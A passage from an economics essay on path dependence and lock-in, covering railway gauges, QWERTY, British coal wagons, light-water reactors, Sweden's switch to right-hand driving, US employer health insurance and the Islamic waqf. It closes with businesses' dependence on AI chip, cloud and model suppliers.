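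Shippers gained less than the railways did. Gross compared rail freight with steamship freight, which never had to cross a break of gauge, on 52 routes from northern ports to southern cities before and after the conversion. On the shortest routes, where a fixed delay at the border made up the largest part of the trip, the railways' share rose from 40% to 56%. But total freight grew no faster on those routes than on the long ones, and the cartel kept nearly all its prices the same. Gross argues that without the cartel, or a merger, the conversion might not have happened at that time or on that scale. If so, the railways' agreement to overcharge their customers also enabled them to escape the lock-in and keep most of the benefit.

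The standard width itself seems to do little harm, since even the engineers who would prefer a broader gauge expect it to bring only a small gain. The greater expense came from the mixture of gauges, which has lasted where networks grew large before anyone valued through traffic. In his wider survey, Puffert notes that Australia and Argentina each still have three regional gauges, and that an estimated cost of $5 billion kept Spain from converting.

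Puffert blames poor foresight for most of this rather than market failure. But in January 1832 an unsigned writer in the *American Rail-road Journal* warned that differing gauges would produce "an infinitude of vexations, transfers and delays", and suggested that two or three of the main states could prevent it by fixing a width in law. There was hardly any track to convert at the time. This supports David's view that public action does most good early, though it's easy to pick out the one correct prediction afterwards.

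### The QWERTY keyboard

Christopher Latham Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, spent about six years rearranging the keys of his writing machine by trial and error to reduce jams. David explains that the metal arms carrying the letters jammed when two rose in quick succession, and that the type struck the paper from underneath, where the typist could not see it. A typist might therefore discover only later that the machine had printed the same letter over and over. The gunmaker Remington, which took over manufacture in 1873, made the last adjustments to the layout.

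There is little support for the popular claim that Sholes designed the layout to slow typists down. Arthur makes this claim in a profile by IIASA, the Austrian research institute where he worked on increasing returns. Smithsonian Magazine's *Fact of Fiction* cites researchers who point out that early users included telegraph operators taking down Morse code, who could not have kept up with the sender on a machine designed to slow them down. Sholes himself was not convinced that he had found the best layout, and he kept devising alternatives for the rest of his life.

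QWERTY had only a small lead at the beginning of the 1880s, when there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Rivals that avoided the jamming problem soon appeared. Some had the "Ideal" keyboard, with one row of ten letters that can spell more than 70% of English words. In David's account, touch typing decided the outcome. It was developed on the Remington in the late 1880s, and the Library of Congress (2023) confirms that early manuals taught the eight-finger method on QWERTY. Offices bought QWERTY machines because trained typists could use them, which gave new typists a reason to learn QWERTY.

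David also points to unequal switching costs. New mechanisms had made it cheap for manufacturers to change the order of the keys, while trained typists could change their habits only with great effort. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of rival machines therefore began to offer QWERTY as an option.

Whether QWERTY's persistence did any harm depends on how good the alternatives were. August Dvorak and William Dealey patented the best-known alternative in 1936, and David cited a wartime US Navy trial in which retraining typists on it repaid its cost within ten days. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. They wrote in *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996) that they had searched several libraries for the Navy report before finding a copy with a group called Dvorak International.

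In its trial of the Dvorak keyboard, the Navy measured the two groups of typists differently, which favored Dvorak. Fourteen typists who retrained on Dvorak went from 32 to 56 words a minute after 83 hours, a gain of 75%. Eighteen others who took extra training on QWERTY started at 29 words a minute and gained only 28%. For the Dvorak typists, the Navy compared the first test with the last. For the QWERTY typists, it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, so some of their early progress counted as part of their starting speed. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that the averaging at the start alone cut the measured gain on QWERTY by almost half. Nobody recorded how the Navy picked the QWERTY group. According to Earle Strong, a professor who ran a later test for the US government's purchasing agency, the officer who conducted the Navy trial was Dvorak,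 who owned the keyboard's patent.

In the 1950s, Strong's typists needed more than 25 days of four-hour sessions on Dvorak to get back to their old speed. Ergonomic studies cited by Liebowitz and Margolis put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6% at most, while Donald Norman, a leading authority on ergonomics, has put it at about 10%. If retraining takes 100 hours and the new layout is then 4% faster, the typist must work roughly another 2,500 hours to make up for the lost time. At 2% it takes 5,000 hours, and at 10% it takes 1,000. A full-time copy typist might have reached 2,500 hours in a couple of years, but somebody who types for an hour each working day would need about ten.

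The calculation is different for a child who has learned neither layout, who by choosing Dvorak would lose only the ability to type quickly on other people's keyboards. Hardware has not been much of an obstacle since the 1980s, when Apple built a switch into its IIc computer that changed the layout from QWERTY to Dvorak. David suspected at the time that few people would use the switch, and few did. Such low use is as consistent with Dvorak having only a small advantage as it is with strong lock-in.

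No one has proven why QWERTY won in the 1890s. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that the makers of other keyboards could have trained typists themselves, but Puffert finds that they give no evidence that any did in the years that mattered, whereas David did show that independent schools taught QWERTY. Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, rejects the idea that QWERTY won by accident and argues that it and its foreign relatives, such as the French AZERTY, were efficient answers to their users' needs. Trials of a keyboard designed in the 1930s can't settle this, because they don't compare QWERTY with the keyboards it beat. David's mechanism is plausible, but the loss looks small, so the most famous example of lock-in is a rather weak argument for public intervention.

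### British coal wagons

In the mid-nineteenth century, it made sense for British collieries to own their railway wagons. The railways saved capital, the collieries could count on having wagons, and regulators protected wagon owners from exploitation by the railways. By the early twentieth century, the arrangement had left the railways hauling a vast number of small, old wagons that they did not control.

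Split ownership kept the wagons in use because no owner acting alone could produce a saving worth sharing. According to *Britain's First Net Zero*, a history of the railways as a network for distributing energy, the coal trade used 600,000 wagons and tens of thousands of small merchants in the mid-twentieth century. If a colliery with 600 wagons had replaced them with large, well-braked ones, the railway would still have needed its short sidings and slow trains for the other 99.9% of the fleet. It would have saved almost nothing, so it could have offered the colliery almost nothing in return. The railways could instead have bought up the fleet and scrapped it, but the law on rates and compensation prevented this.

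Scott (2001), in *Path dependence and Britain's "coal wagon problem"*, examines why attempts to modernise Britain's coal wagons before 1939 failed. In one attempt in the 1920s, the Great Western Railway offered collieries a 5% rebate on coal carried in twenty-ton wagons, about twice the usual size. Many pits would have had to rebuild their loading equipment to use the larger wagons, and the rebate gave them little reason to do so.

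Van Vleck's *Delivering Coal by Road and Rail in Britain* (1997) defends Britain's small, old coal wagons because they saved on road haulage, but accepts that they may have raised some railway costs. Scott's direct reply, *The efficiency of Britain's silly little bobtailed coal wagons* (1999), estimates that replacing them would have cut operating costs by 56%, and even half that saving would make the wagons a costly mistake.

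Events after nationalisation support Scott on ownership, but they also suggest that his savings would have taken a long time. The new single owner scrapped the old wooden wagons but replaced most of them with steel ones that held only 16 tons, because pits and coal yards were still equipped for small wagons. Trains of large hoppers came into use only in the mid-1960s, after Richard Beeching's 1963 report made clear that the railway would stop delivering single wagonloads to small yards. The regime included the yards and merchants as well as the wagons, so changing the owner dealt with only part of it.

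### Light-water nuclear reactors

Most nuclear power stations use ordinary water, which engineers call light water, to carry heat away from the fuel and to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Rival designs used gas and graphite, or heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. In *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in* (1990), the economist Robin Cowan traced the success of light water to the US Navy. The Navy needed a reactor small enough for a submarine, and Hyman Rickover, who ran its programme, backed light water. When the American government wanted to build a civilian power station quickly, to show during the Cold War that nuclear technology had peaceful uses, Rickover's team had a design nearly ready. The station opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957. As Puffert summarises Cowan's argument, the political value of speed outweighed the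 value of finding the most efficient reactor.

Large amounts of public money then supported the industry. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) estimates that the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the civilian programme, accounted for about 20% of all federal research spending just after the war and about 10% by the early 1960s. Around 40% of the Commission's share went to power reactors, or very roughly 8% of federal research spending at first and 4% later. Congress also limited what the industry would have to pay after an accident. The department estimates, with great uncertainty, that this protection was worth at least as much up to 2005 as the Commission's entire research budget for civilian power reactors from 1954 to 1972. Because a liability cap helps any design a power company might buy, it explains the early market for reactors better than it explains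 which design won.

The manufacturers did more to favour the light-water design. From 1963, General Electric and Westinghouse sold complete light-water stations at fixed prices and lost money on them, which they hoped to recover from later orders. They behaved like the landowner in the previous section who grants cheap leases to the first firms in a new town, but both companies were promoting the technology they already knew from their naval work, and the American market had no equally committed owner of a rival design to bid against them.

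The last step in Cowan's account is learning, as each new station gave engineers and operators more experience with light water. A buyer in the late 1960s was therefore comparing a design with a track record against designs that had hardly any. Even France, which had developed its own gas-cooled reactors, changed to light water in 1969. Cowan argued on scientific and engineering grounds that one of the alternatives might have turned out better with the same amount of development. Seto and colleagues accept much of this account, and so does the trade press. *Pressuring light water*, in Nuclear Engineering International, calls his study a landmark and agrees that the choice owed more to outside circumstances than to the technology.

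A good deal of evidence points the other way, though. Nuclear Engineering International itself notes that in the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate. Light water therefore had to overtake a competitor that was ahead in generating electricity. Rich governments also backed the alternatives. Britain persisted with gas cooling for decades, but one of its advanced stations, Dungeness B, was begun in the mid-1960s and produced no power until 1983. An American gas-cooled station at Fort St. Vrain in Colorado closed in 1989 after about ten years of frequent breakdowns. Canada's heavy-water reactors worked well and found some buyers abroad, but never came close to displacing light water.

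The learning effect is also less certain than it seems. American light-water stations cost several times more in the 1980s than in the late 1960s, partly because safety rules became stricter, although steady gains from experience should have made them cheaper. Experience may still have made them more reliable and easier to license.

None of this is a fair test of Cowan's claim, because no rival design had as many units, or as many years of correction, as light water. A poor result from the third or fourth station of a kind may only reflect inexperience with the design. Customers need no new equipment to use electricity from a gas-cooled reactor, so a power company could leave the light-water regime without waiting for its neighbours, but it would have to pay for the early mistakes. Nobody knows how much those mistakes would have cost for the best alternative, or whether the mature design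 would have been worth it, so the claim that a better reactor lost is still a conjecture.

### Sweden changes sides

Swedes had driven on the left since 1734, and by the twentieth century the rule had long outlived its original reason, if it ever had one. This was an extreme case of lock-in by adoption, because a driver who changes sides alone will probably crash, whereas a railway that converts alone only loses some traffic. Gradual change is no safer, since a road is far more dangerous when half the drivers have switched than when none have. Private correction could not work either, because nobody owned driving on the right and could pay people to start.

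Neither side of the road is better in itself, but Sweden drove on the left while Norway, Finland and Denmark drove on the right. Most cars in Sweden, including those made there, also had the steering wheel on the left, so the driver sat next to the kerb and had to pull far out to see whether it was safe to overtake. Even so, 83% of voters in an advisory referendum in October 1955 chose to stay on the left. Parliament decided in 1963 to change anyway. The number of cars had more than doubled since the vote and was still rising quickly, so every year of delay made the change more expensive.

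A special commission spent four years preparing. Workers altered road junctions and put up or moved about 360,000 signs. Bus companies bought around 1,000 new buses and rebuilt some 8,000 old ones so that the doors opened on the other side, and Stockholm gave up most of its trams. The commission printed its logo on milk cartons and held a contest for a song to remind people of the date. In the early hours of Sunday 3 September 1967, the police kept nearly all private traffic off the roads. At 4:50 the remaining vehicles stopped, crossed to the other side of the road and waited until 5:00 to drive on.

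Sweden's 1967 switch to driving on the right cost about 628 million kronor, or some 80 kronor per person. There were 125 accidents on the first Monday after the switch, none of them fatal, compared with between 130 and 198 on recent Mondays, although many people had feared a wave of accidents. Road deaths fell from 1,313 in 1966 to 1,077 in 1967, then rose to 1,262 in 1968, apparently because drivers were careful at first and became less so as they got used to the new side. These figures show that the switch was safe, but they are not good evidence of a lasting gain in safety. The more certain benefit is that Swedish roads and cars now match those of neighbouring countries.

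Sweden could switch to driving on the right because one authority set the rules for every road in the country and hardly anyone made a living from the old arrangement. No group was in the position of the colliery owners, who had wagons to protect and a legal right to compensation. The government also had to be willing to go against the clear result of a 1955 referendum. Voters may have made the common mistake of weighing the disadvantages of changing but not those of postponing the change, but a majority of people inside a locked-in regime can also have good reasons for keeping it.

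### The five cases compared

In the table, "harmful" means that people would probably have been better off if the design had changed earlier. Railway gauge has two ratings because the standard width and the mixture of widths had very different effects.

| Case | Why people chose it | What reinforced it | Was there a better alternative? | Cost of change | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway gauge | Stephenson kept the width of the coal lines he knew | Connections with neighbouring railways | A broader gauge, by a little; a single gauge, by a lot | At least $1.2 million in the American South in 1886; an estimated $5 billion in Spain | Standard width harmless; mixed gauges harmful |
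| QWERTY | Sholes wanted fewer jams | Touch typists and offices each followed the other | Dvorak, by perhaps 2–10% | About 100 hours of retraining for each typist | Disputed; any harm is small |
| British coal wagons | Colliery ownership suited both collieries and railways | Split ownership, regulation, and pits and yards built for small wagons | Yes: large wagons under railway control | Replacement of most of the fleet and its equipment, and a change in property rights | Harmful |
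| Light-water reactors | The US Navy needed a submarine reactor, and the government then wanted a power station quickly | Subsidies, sales at a loss, and engineering experience | Possibly, but no rival had equal development | Unknown | Disputed |
| Driving on the left in Sweden | Custom since 1734 | The danger of changing alone | Yes, once the neighbours and most cars suited the right | 628 million kronor and four years of preparation | Mildly harmful; undone in 1967 |

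## Economic institutions that outlasted their reasons

Tax rules, insurance systems and charities are usually harder to change than the side of the road people drive on, because many of the people whose approval is needed benefit from the current arrangement. The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) that increasing returns are at least as common in politics as in the markets Arthur studied, and often harder to reverse.

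### Why a rule can be harder to leave than a machine

People who dislike their employer can look for another job, but they have to obey a law they dislike until enough others agree to change it. Everyone who would gain from a better law benefits whether or not they campaigned for it, so each of them is tempted to leave the campaigning to others. Meanwhile, firms hire staff who understand the existing law, families plan around it, and organisations grow up to administer it, so all of them would lose something if it were repealed.

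Rules also affect who has the power to change the rules. Pierson illustrates increasing returns with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The first draw moves red's share from a half to either one-third or two-thirds, while the hundredth moves it by less than one percentage point. The same would happen if the balls were officials, and the official drawn each year appointed a new colleague from the same faction. The final balance could be almost anything, but the early appointments would largely decide it. Whoever holds authority can also rewrite the rules to gain more of it. Pierson thinks a small advantage can grow in this way until opponents no longer bother to fight.

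Some of this rigidity is deliberate. Legislators who expect to lose the next election may protect an agency from their rivals with procedures that they themselves cannot easily undo. A ruler can also gain by giving up power. If a king lets parliament control taxation, his subjects can trust him not to seize what they earn, and the economy grows faster.

A firm with a bad machine finds out when its rivals undercut it, but a bad law seldom faces competition, and there may be no price or profit figure that shows the damage. Politicians who understand the problem may still leave it alone, because the drawbacks of a change come before the next election and most of the benefits after it. In 1981 President Reagan's budget director, David Stockman, refused to spend political capital on the long-term finances of Social Security, the public pension system, because he saw them as "some other guy's problem"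 in 2010.

The private correction that Liebowitz and Margolis relied on helps little here, because nobody can patent a tax code, and Pierson notes that institutions create patents and capital markets in the first place. He concedes that governments can sometimes force a change that no market could organise, as Britain's did with metric units. He thinks this works best when switching costs are low and the main difficulty is getting everyone to move at once, as was roughly the case in Sweden.

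Pierson's article is mostly an argument about mechanisms. Much of its evidence shows that political organisations last a long time, which could be because of lock-in or because people find them useful. The history of a particular institution can help to separate these explanations.

### How Americans came to get health insurance from employers

Fewer than 10% of Americans had health insurance in 1940, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, but the share was already growing. The Blue Cross plans had shown that selling insurance to whole workforces reduced adverse selection, the tendency of people who expect to be ill to buy more insurance than others. Insurers therefore had good reason to look for customers through employers before the government became involved.

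During the Second World War, the US government controlled wages while employers competed for scarce workers. The National War Labor Board did not count health premiums as wages, so companies that could not raise pay could offer insurance instead. From 1943, tax officials also let workers exclude their employers' premium contributions from taxable income. By then most workers were starting to pay income tax, which, according to the journal Tax Notes, encouraged unions to bargain for untaxed benefits.

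The wartime labour shortage was long over by 1953, when the tax authority ruled that employers' contributions were taxable income after all. That was probably the easiest time to end the exemption. Congress instead chose to keep a wartime arrangement that had arisen without a long-term plan, and wrote it into the tax code of 1954 as section 106. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health Care Finance* (2015), Congress also removed the earlier limits on how much insurance could be tax-free.

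Employer health plans now cover almost 157 million Americans under retirement age (Los Angeles Times, *Health insurance costs keep climbing for American workers, survey finds*, 2026). The figures come from a yearly survey of employers by the research organisation KFF. The average family premium is $28,303, of which the worker pays $7,471 (KFF Health News, *Job-Based Health Plan Costs Rise, With Little Relief in Sight*, 2026). The worker's contribution rose by 9% in a year, while earnings rose by 3.7%. In 2011 the average family premium was $15,220 (Shutt, *Cost of employer-sponsored health insurance plans rises again*, 2026).

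The employer pays the other $20,833. Most economists think employers recover most of this through lower wages, but payslips don't show what workers would otherwise have earned. People can therefore see that insurance is expensive but not what the arrangement costs them, which is the missing price in Pierson's argument.

The tax rule also makes it expensive for a worker to leave an employer plan individually. If the employer paid the $20,833 as wages instead, a worker who pays 30% of extra earnings in income and payroll tax would keep about $14,580 and need another $6,250 to buy the same plan at the same price. The gap would be about $4,170 at a tax rate of 20% and $8,330 at 40%, so the exemption is worth most to people with high earnings. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, estimated that workers would have faced $352 billion in extra tax in 2022 without such plans.

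### Why reforms left it in place

Congress has mostly added programmes for people whom employers do not cover. In 1965 it created Medicare for older people and Medicaid for many of the poor. A 1986 law let people who leave a job keep their employer's insurance for a time if they pay the full premium. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 subsidised insurance for people who buy their own, and penalised larger employers that offered none.

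Each of these additions was easier than replacing employer insurance. A programme for uninsured people needs money and administrators for that group only. A replacement would need a new source of cover for 157 million people, many of whom would fear losing a doctor or a generous plan. Even if the total cost fell, funding it through taxes would also make the public notice a cost that is largely hidden while employers pay it. The additions probably made replacement harder too, because they helped the people with the strongest complaints, leaving fewer of them to demand a new system.

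The Affordable Care Act did include one measure aimed directly at the exemption, a tax on the most expensive employer plans that was due to begin in 2018. Congress postponed the tax and then repealed it in 2019, before anyone had paid it. The exemption was costing the federal government $329 billion in revenue in 2015, according to the Petrie-Flom Center, but that loss was spread over all taxpayers, while workers with generous plans, their unions and their employers knew what they would lose under the tax.

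*Protecting Americans’ Coverage Together (PACT)*, a campaign by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main business lobby, gives a simpler explanation. It says employer insurance survives because it is efficient and both firms and workers value it. This has some support, since group purchase still reduces adverse selection and employers make sacrifices to keep offering plans. The manager of a New York contractor with about 25 workers told the Los Angeles Times that the firm had to compete for staff, so it cut bonuses and stopped its annual picnic to avoid passing on a 25% rise in premiums.

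But workers are choosing between insurance with a large tax advantage and wages without one, so their preference for the insurance does not show that they would want an employer to choose it if the tax treatment were equal. The Cato Institute argues that the employer's plan is probably not the worker's first choice. Enrollment numbers cannot settle this. A fairer test would give people who arrange their own insurance the same tax relief and access to an equally broad group, and count how many workers kept their employer's plan. The benefits are also uneven. At firms with fewer than 200 workers, 32% of covered workers are in plans that require them to pay more than half of the family premium, compared with 6% at larger firms.

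Even if most people would prefer another system, abolishing the exemption all at once could do harm. The Congressional Research Service's *The Tax Exclusion for Employer-Provided Health Insurance* warns that simple repeal would also end the tax relief for employer-paid disability insurance and some medical savings accounts, and that it could be difficult to design a replacement that protects people with high medical costs. Judging by its switching costs and its defenders, employer insurance is locked in, but how much worse it is than the best achievable alternative remains disputed.

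### The waqf, an endowment made to last for ever

A waqf is a trust under Islamic law. Traditionally, an owner permanently gave up land or buildings so that the income would pay for a stated service, such as a mosque, a school or a soup kitchen. The founder set the terms in a deed, a manager carried them out, and a judge supervised. *The Provision of Public Goods under Islamic Law* (Kuran 2001) dates the legal form to the eighth century, more than a hundred years after the birth of Islam.

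Kuran argues that piety was only one motive for founding a waqf. Rulers often confiscated private fortunes but hesitated to seize property the law treated as sacred. In the two and a half centuries before 1517, six rulers of Egypt tried to take over major waqfs and largely failed. A founder could therefore protect a family's income by becoming the first manager, drawing a salary and employing relatives, as long as the waqf also served the public. As with Pierson's king, permanence made the promise believable. It also suited people with influence over the law, since members of the ruling class founded 80 to 90% of the waqfs in eighteenth-century Turkey.

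According to Kuran, waqfs held about an eighth of Egypt's farmland and three-quarters of Turkey's in the early twentieth century. In the late eighteenth century, some 20,000 Ottoman waqfs had a combined income of about a third of the state's revenue. These estimates rest on debatable assumptions, and they measure how much property waqfs held, not how badly they used it.

Kuran's argument that waqfs wasted resources begins with the limits on their managers. If trade routes moved and left a travellers' inn empty, its manager could not spend the waqf's income on running a port instead. Income from a waqf that had lost its purpose went to the poor, which limited the loss but could leave other services short. A manager could not turn a cabbage farm into an orchard if the founder had specified cabbages, or combine several small endowments to build a larger water system, unless the deeds allowed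 it. In 1789 the manager of a large charity in Jerusalem refused to appoint a money changer, although some of the staff wanted one, because the deed, written 237 years earlier, did not provide for the post.

Cash endowments, or cash waqfs, show the cost of rigid deeds more clearly. They became common in the Ottoman Empire in the sixteenth century and earned income by lending at interest, often at a rate the founder had fixed. When market rates rose, managers in eighteenth-century Bursa borrowed from the waqfs they ran and lent the money to moneylenders in Ankara and Istanbul at higher rates. If the fixed rate was 10% and the market rate 15%, a manager who borrowed 1,000 coins could keep 50 a year. A more flexible deed would have let the waqf earn that money for its school. Only about a fifth of the cash waqfs lasted longer than a century.

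### Did the waqf hold back the corporation?

Kuran's larger claim is that the waqf's restrictions kept other forms of organisation from developing. A corporation is a legal person that can own property, survive its members and change its own rules. In Europe, religious orders and universities became corporations from the tenth century onwards, and cities, guilds and eventually businesses adopted the form. A waqf could last as long as a corporation, but it had no legal personality and could not freely redirect its resources. Kuran suggests that groups of waqfs might otherwise have grown into city governments, which merchants could then have copied. Instead, most Middle Eastern businesses remained partnerships of two or three people until the nineteenth century. In *Institutional Roots of Authoritarian Rule in the Middle East*, Kuran (2013) adds that waqfs could not join lasting coalitions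 against the ruler because their purposes were fixed.

Kuran's best evidence comes from the changes that replaced the old waqf system. Istanbul opened a modern municipality in 1856, and other cities followed. These municipalities could tax residents, set budgets and pipe water to individual homes, whereas waqfs had typically supplied public fountains. Later reforms gave waqfs legal personality and boards with wide powers. Both changes fit Kuran's view that the old rules were too rigid. But the municipalities were copied from Europe while European governments were pressing for influence over Middle Eastern cities, so their adoption doesn't clearly show which system worked better.

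Many historians think Kuran exaggerates the rigidity. The anthropologist Nada Moumtaz (2021), in *Calling All Waqf Haters*, says that scholars have debunked the idea of the waqf as an obstacle to the free market, and cites the historian Randi Deguilhem's finding that waqf properties often changed hands. The historian Miriam Hoexter, in *The Idea of Charity*, explains that this was possible because the law allowed exchanges of property and very long leases in exceptional cases. Governments also had considerable control over the largest endowments. For example, the founders of one great waqf intended its income for the poor of Mecca and Medina, but the rulers of Algiers sent them only part of it and spent some of the rest on other public needs.

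Kuran accepts that people often got round the rules, but argues that doing so required time, lawsuits and bribes. Leases of buildings, for instance, could run for only one year, so managers signed long contracts that periodically lapsed for a few days. This gave tenants a reason to make repairs, but their descendants sometimes claimed to own the property. He also points out that court records cannot show changes that managers never attempted because they expected trouble. This is a fair reply, but it also makes the total loss nearly impossible to measure. A comparative study that Hoexter herself reports gives him some support, as it found endowments in other civilisations more flexible in many ways. English judges, for example, were already discouraging similar perpetual trusts in the fourteenth century.

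The evidence that rigid endowments caused a whole region's economic decline is much weaker. In MERIP's *Timur Kuran, The Long Divergence* (2011), a review of Kuran's later book, the historian Roger Owen objects that parts of the world without Islamic law, such as China, had many of the same handicaps. He also thinks Kuran neglects imperialism, including the trading privileges that European powers obtained for their own merchants and those they protected. But he credits Kuran with drawing attention to how private organisations developed. Kuran himself attributes the absence of corporations partly to an older aversion in Islamic law to recognising separate bodies within the Muslim community. The evidence supports him on how hard it was to change a particular waqf, but nobody can say how much this contributed to the region's later poverty.

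### An accident and a design

Employer insurance shows how a regime can acquire defenders after it has begun. A tax rule created a benefit that a large group of people did not want to lose, and Congress then wrote the rule into permanent law. Rising costs did not bring a replacement, because the legislators who would have had to vote for one were accountable to that group. By contrast, no law kept typists on QWERTY, and the southern railways changed their gauge once they could do so profitably.

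Even an agreement like the southern railways' might not have been enough to change a waqf. Its manager, staff and beneficiaries might all have wanted to turn an empty inn into a school and still have lacked the legal power, because the founder had died without allowing it. An expiry date in the deed would have given that power back to the living, but also weakened the protection that made founders willing to give.

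Partial relief probably helped both regimes last. Kuran argues that managers and judges who could depart from a deed's terms had less reason to challenge the sacred principle behind it. New American health programmes reduced the pressure to replace employer plans. The departures from deeds still did some good, and an AI system that enforced every deed exactly would have prevented them.

By the nineteenth century, corruption and poor management had damaged the waqfs' reputation so badly that governments could seize their property on a large scale with much less resistance than earlier rulers had met. The seizures provided land for roads and income for the state, but some of the property went to well-connected private groups. They also removed much of the protection against confiscation that had led people to found waqfs.

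## How businesses and governments become dependent on AI suppliers

An insurer that uses AI to answer customers usually depends on several suppliers. It may pay a software company that rents a model from an AI lab. The lab may in turn run the model on a cloud provider's computers, which contain chips that another company designed. The insurer could replace some of these suppliers in a week but could hardly replace others at all, so the strength of lock-in has to be judged separately for each one.

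### Chips and cloud computing

Nvidia designs most of the chips that train and run AI models, and programmers control those chips with Nvidia's own software, CUDA. International Business Times' *10 Best AI Chip Makers in 2026* (2026) attributes Nvidia's pricing power to developers who trained on CUDA and find it costly to switch. A lab that changes chips has to rewrite and retest its code and retrain its engineers. The article puts Nvidia's share of AI accelerators at 80–85%. A month later, Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) put its share of the AI chip market at about 70%, probably because the two articles define the market differently.

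The largest buyers can afford to move away from Nvidia. Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are all investing in their own chips, and Tom's Hardware reports a forecast that servers with custom chips will make up 27.8% of AI server shipments in 2026. But the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the chips for all five companies and for Nvidia, and it has nearly 90% of the market for the most advanced chip manufacturing. A company that stops using Nvidia's CUDA software therefore still depends on TSMC. A hospital that rents a finished model never deals with CUDA directly, but the price it pays reflects Nvidia's market position.

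Fast growth weakens the hold of equipment that customers already own. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that the total capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, chips more than a year old provide at most 30% of the total, so a rival could win most of the market without anyone scrapping an Nvidia machine. British railways, by contrast, remained tied to their existing coal wagons. However, code and programming habits last longer than chips.

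Amazon had 26% of the cloud computing market in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to Synergy Research figures in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). A customer that leaves a provider has to move its data and rewrite any software that uses the provider's own services. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) lists long contracts, bundling and opaque prices as further obstacles to leaving. The EU's Data Act is meant to reduce some of the customer's switching costs.

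TelecomTV reports that newer AI clouds such as CoreWeave are eroding the market shares of established providers. This doesn't necessarily mean that customers switch easily. The market grew by 55% in a year, so more than a third of the spending was new. Amazon's cloud revenue grew by 39%, more slowly than the market, so its share could fall even if it kept every customer.

### Models

The leading supplier of models has changed quickly. Tech Times' *Claude Overtakes ChatGPT in U.S. Business AI Payments for the First Time* (2026) reports payment data from more than 50,000 American companies that use the spending platform Ramp. The share paying Anthropic rose from 9% in May 2025 to 34.4% in April 2026, when 32.3% paid OpenAI.

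Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic receives 55% of what businesses spend on using models through an application programming interface (API), a connection that lets one program use another. OpenAI receives 31% and Google 9%. A year earlier the shares were 40%, 27% and 21%. But a survey of 100 very large companies, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast*, put OpenAI's share of spending on models at about 56% in January 2026. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, and Andreessen Horowitz, which ran the survey, has invested in OpenAI.

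These changes show that the market is open to newcomers, but they don't show that customers move existing work. In the Ramp data, OpenAI's share fell by only about one point in the year that Anthropic's rose by 26 points, so many of Anthropic's new customers probably kept their existing supplier and added Anthropic. Menlo also found that total business spending on AI rose more than fivefold. If API spending grew as fast, Google's API revenue more than doubled even though its share fell by over half.

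*Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) gives a more direct measure. In October 2026, VentureBeat asked people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees whether their company had replaced the model inside a working AI system in the past year. Forty-seven percent said yes. Of those, 70% said the change took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, 36% said it took more than a month, and only 13% said it took almost no effort. In 45% of cases, either performance fell and the company had to rework the application, or the company went back to the old model. The question would also count a move to a newer model from the same supplier, so the share of companies that changed supplier could be much lower than 47%.

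The work of switching models comes from everything engineers have fitted to the old one, including its instructions, the tools it can use and the tests it has to pass. Some companies also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples, and that training does not carry over to a replacement. PayPal's head of AI product told VentureBeat that the company now fine-tunes less, partly because it has to start again with each new model.

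Switching models takes a few weeks of engineering, far less than the four years Sweden took to prepare for driving on the right. But the work adds up for a company that always wants the best model, because a new one arrives every few months. The Decoder reports that many large companies stay with older models that work well enough. Liebowitz and Margolis would call that harmless persistence, and they would be right as long as the old model does the job.

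Many customers also have alternatives. In the same January survey, 81% of companies used three or more families of models, up from 68% less than a year earlier. These companies have staff who know another supplier's product and a contract they can expand. But OpenAI leads in chatbots and customer support, and Anthropic in software development, so a company with three suppliers may use each for a different job and face separate switching costs for each.

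Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give customers another way to reduce their dependence on a supplier. The best are only some months behind the leading models. According to Menlo, open-weight models account for 19% of business usage, up from 11% a year earlier, but only 4% of spending. Brookings attributes the continued dominance of closed models to lock-in, and notes that hundreds of applications faced costly migrations when OpenAI changed how they connected to GPT-3.5. The executives in the January survey gave other reasons for preferring closed models, such as faster improvement and data security. Even a little-used open model limits what a closed supplier can do, because no one can withdraw a copy that a customer already has.

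### Stored memories and connected accounts

An assistant that remembers its user can be hard to leave even when rivals have equally good models. Alex Komoroske, who runs a company in this field, makes this argument in Techdirt's *Why Centralized AI Is Not Our Inevitable Future*. He accepts that only a few companies may be able to afford to build leading models. He sees more danger in bundling those models with the stored record of users' conversations, preferences and personal details, because anyone who changes model then loses that record. He argues that, besides a right to export the record, people should be able to keep it private from the provider and move freely between services.

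This kind of dependence is plausible. A model's lead may last only months, but a user's record grows with every conversation, and a user who switches suppliers has to explain everything again. This works like Arthur's increasing returns, except that the benefit grows with a person's own past use rather than with other people's adoptions. The hypothetical benefits office has the same problem on a larger scale, since only its agents can read ten years of case histories.

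Nobody seems to publish market shares for stored context, so the closest measure is how many people have tried each service. PYMNTS's *Data Shows Consumers Are Locking in Their AI Habits Early* (2026) surveyed 840 Americans who used a dedicated AI platform and found that 83% had used ChatGPT at least once, 48% Google's Gemini and 30% Microsoft's Copilot. Employers also influence which AI tools people use. According to PYMNTS's *Captive at Work, Adopted at Home*, 78% of workers whose employer provides or requires an AI tool also use it for personal tasks.

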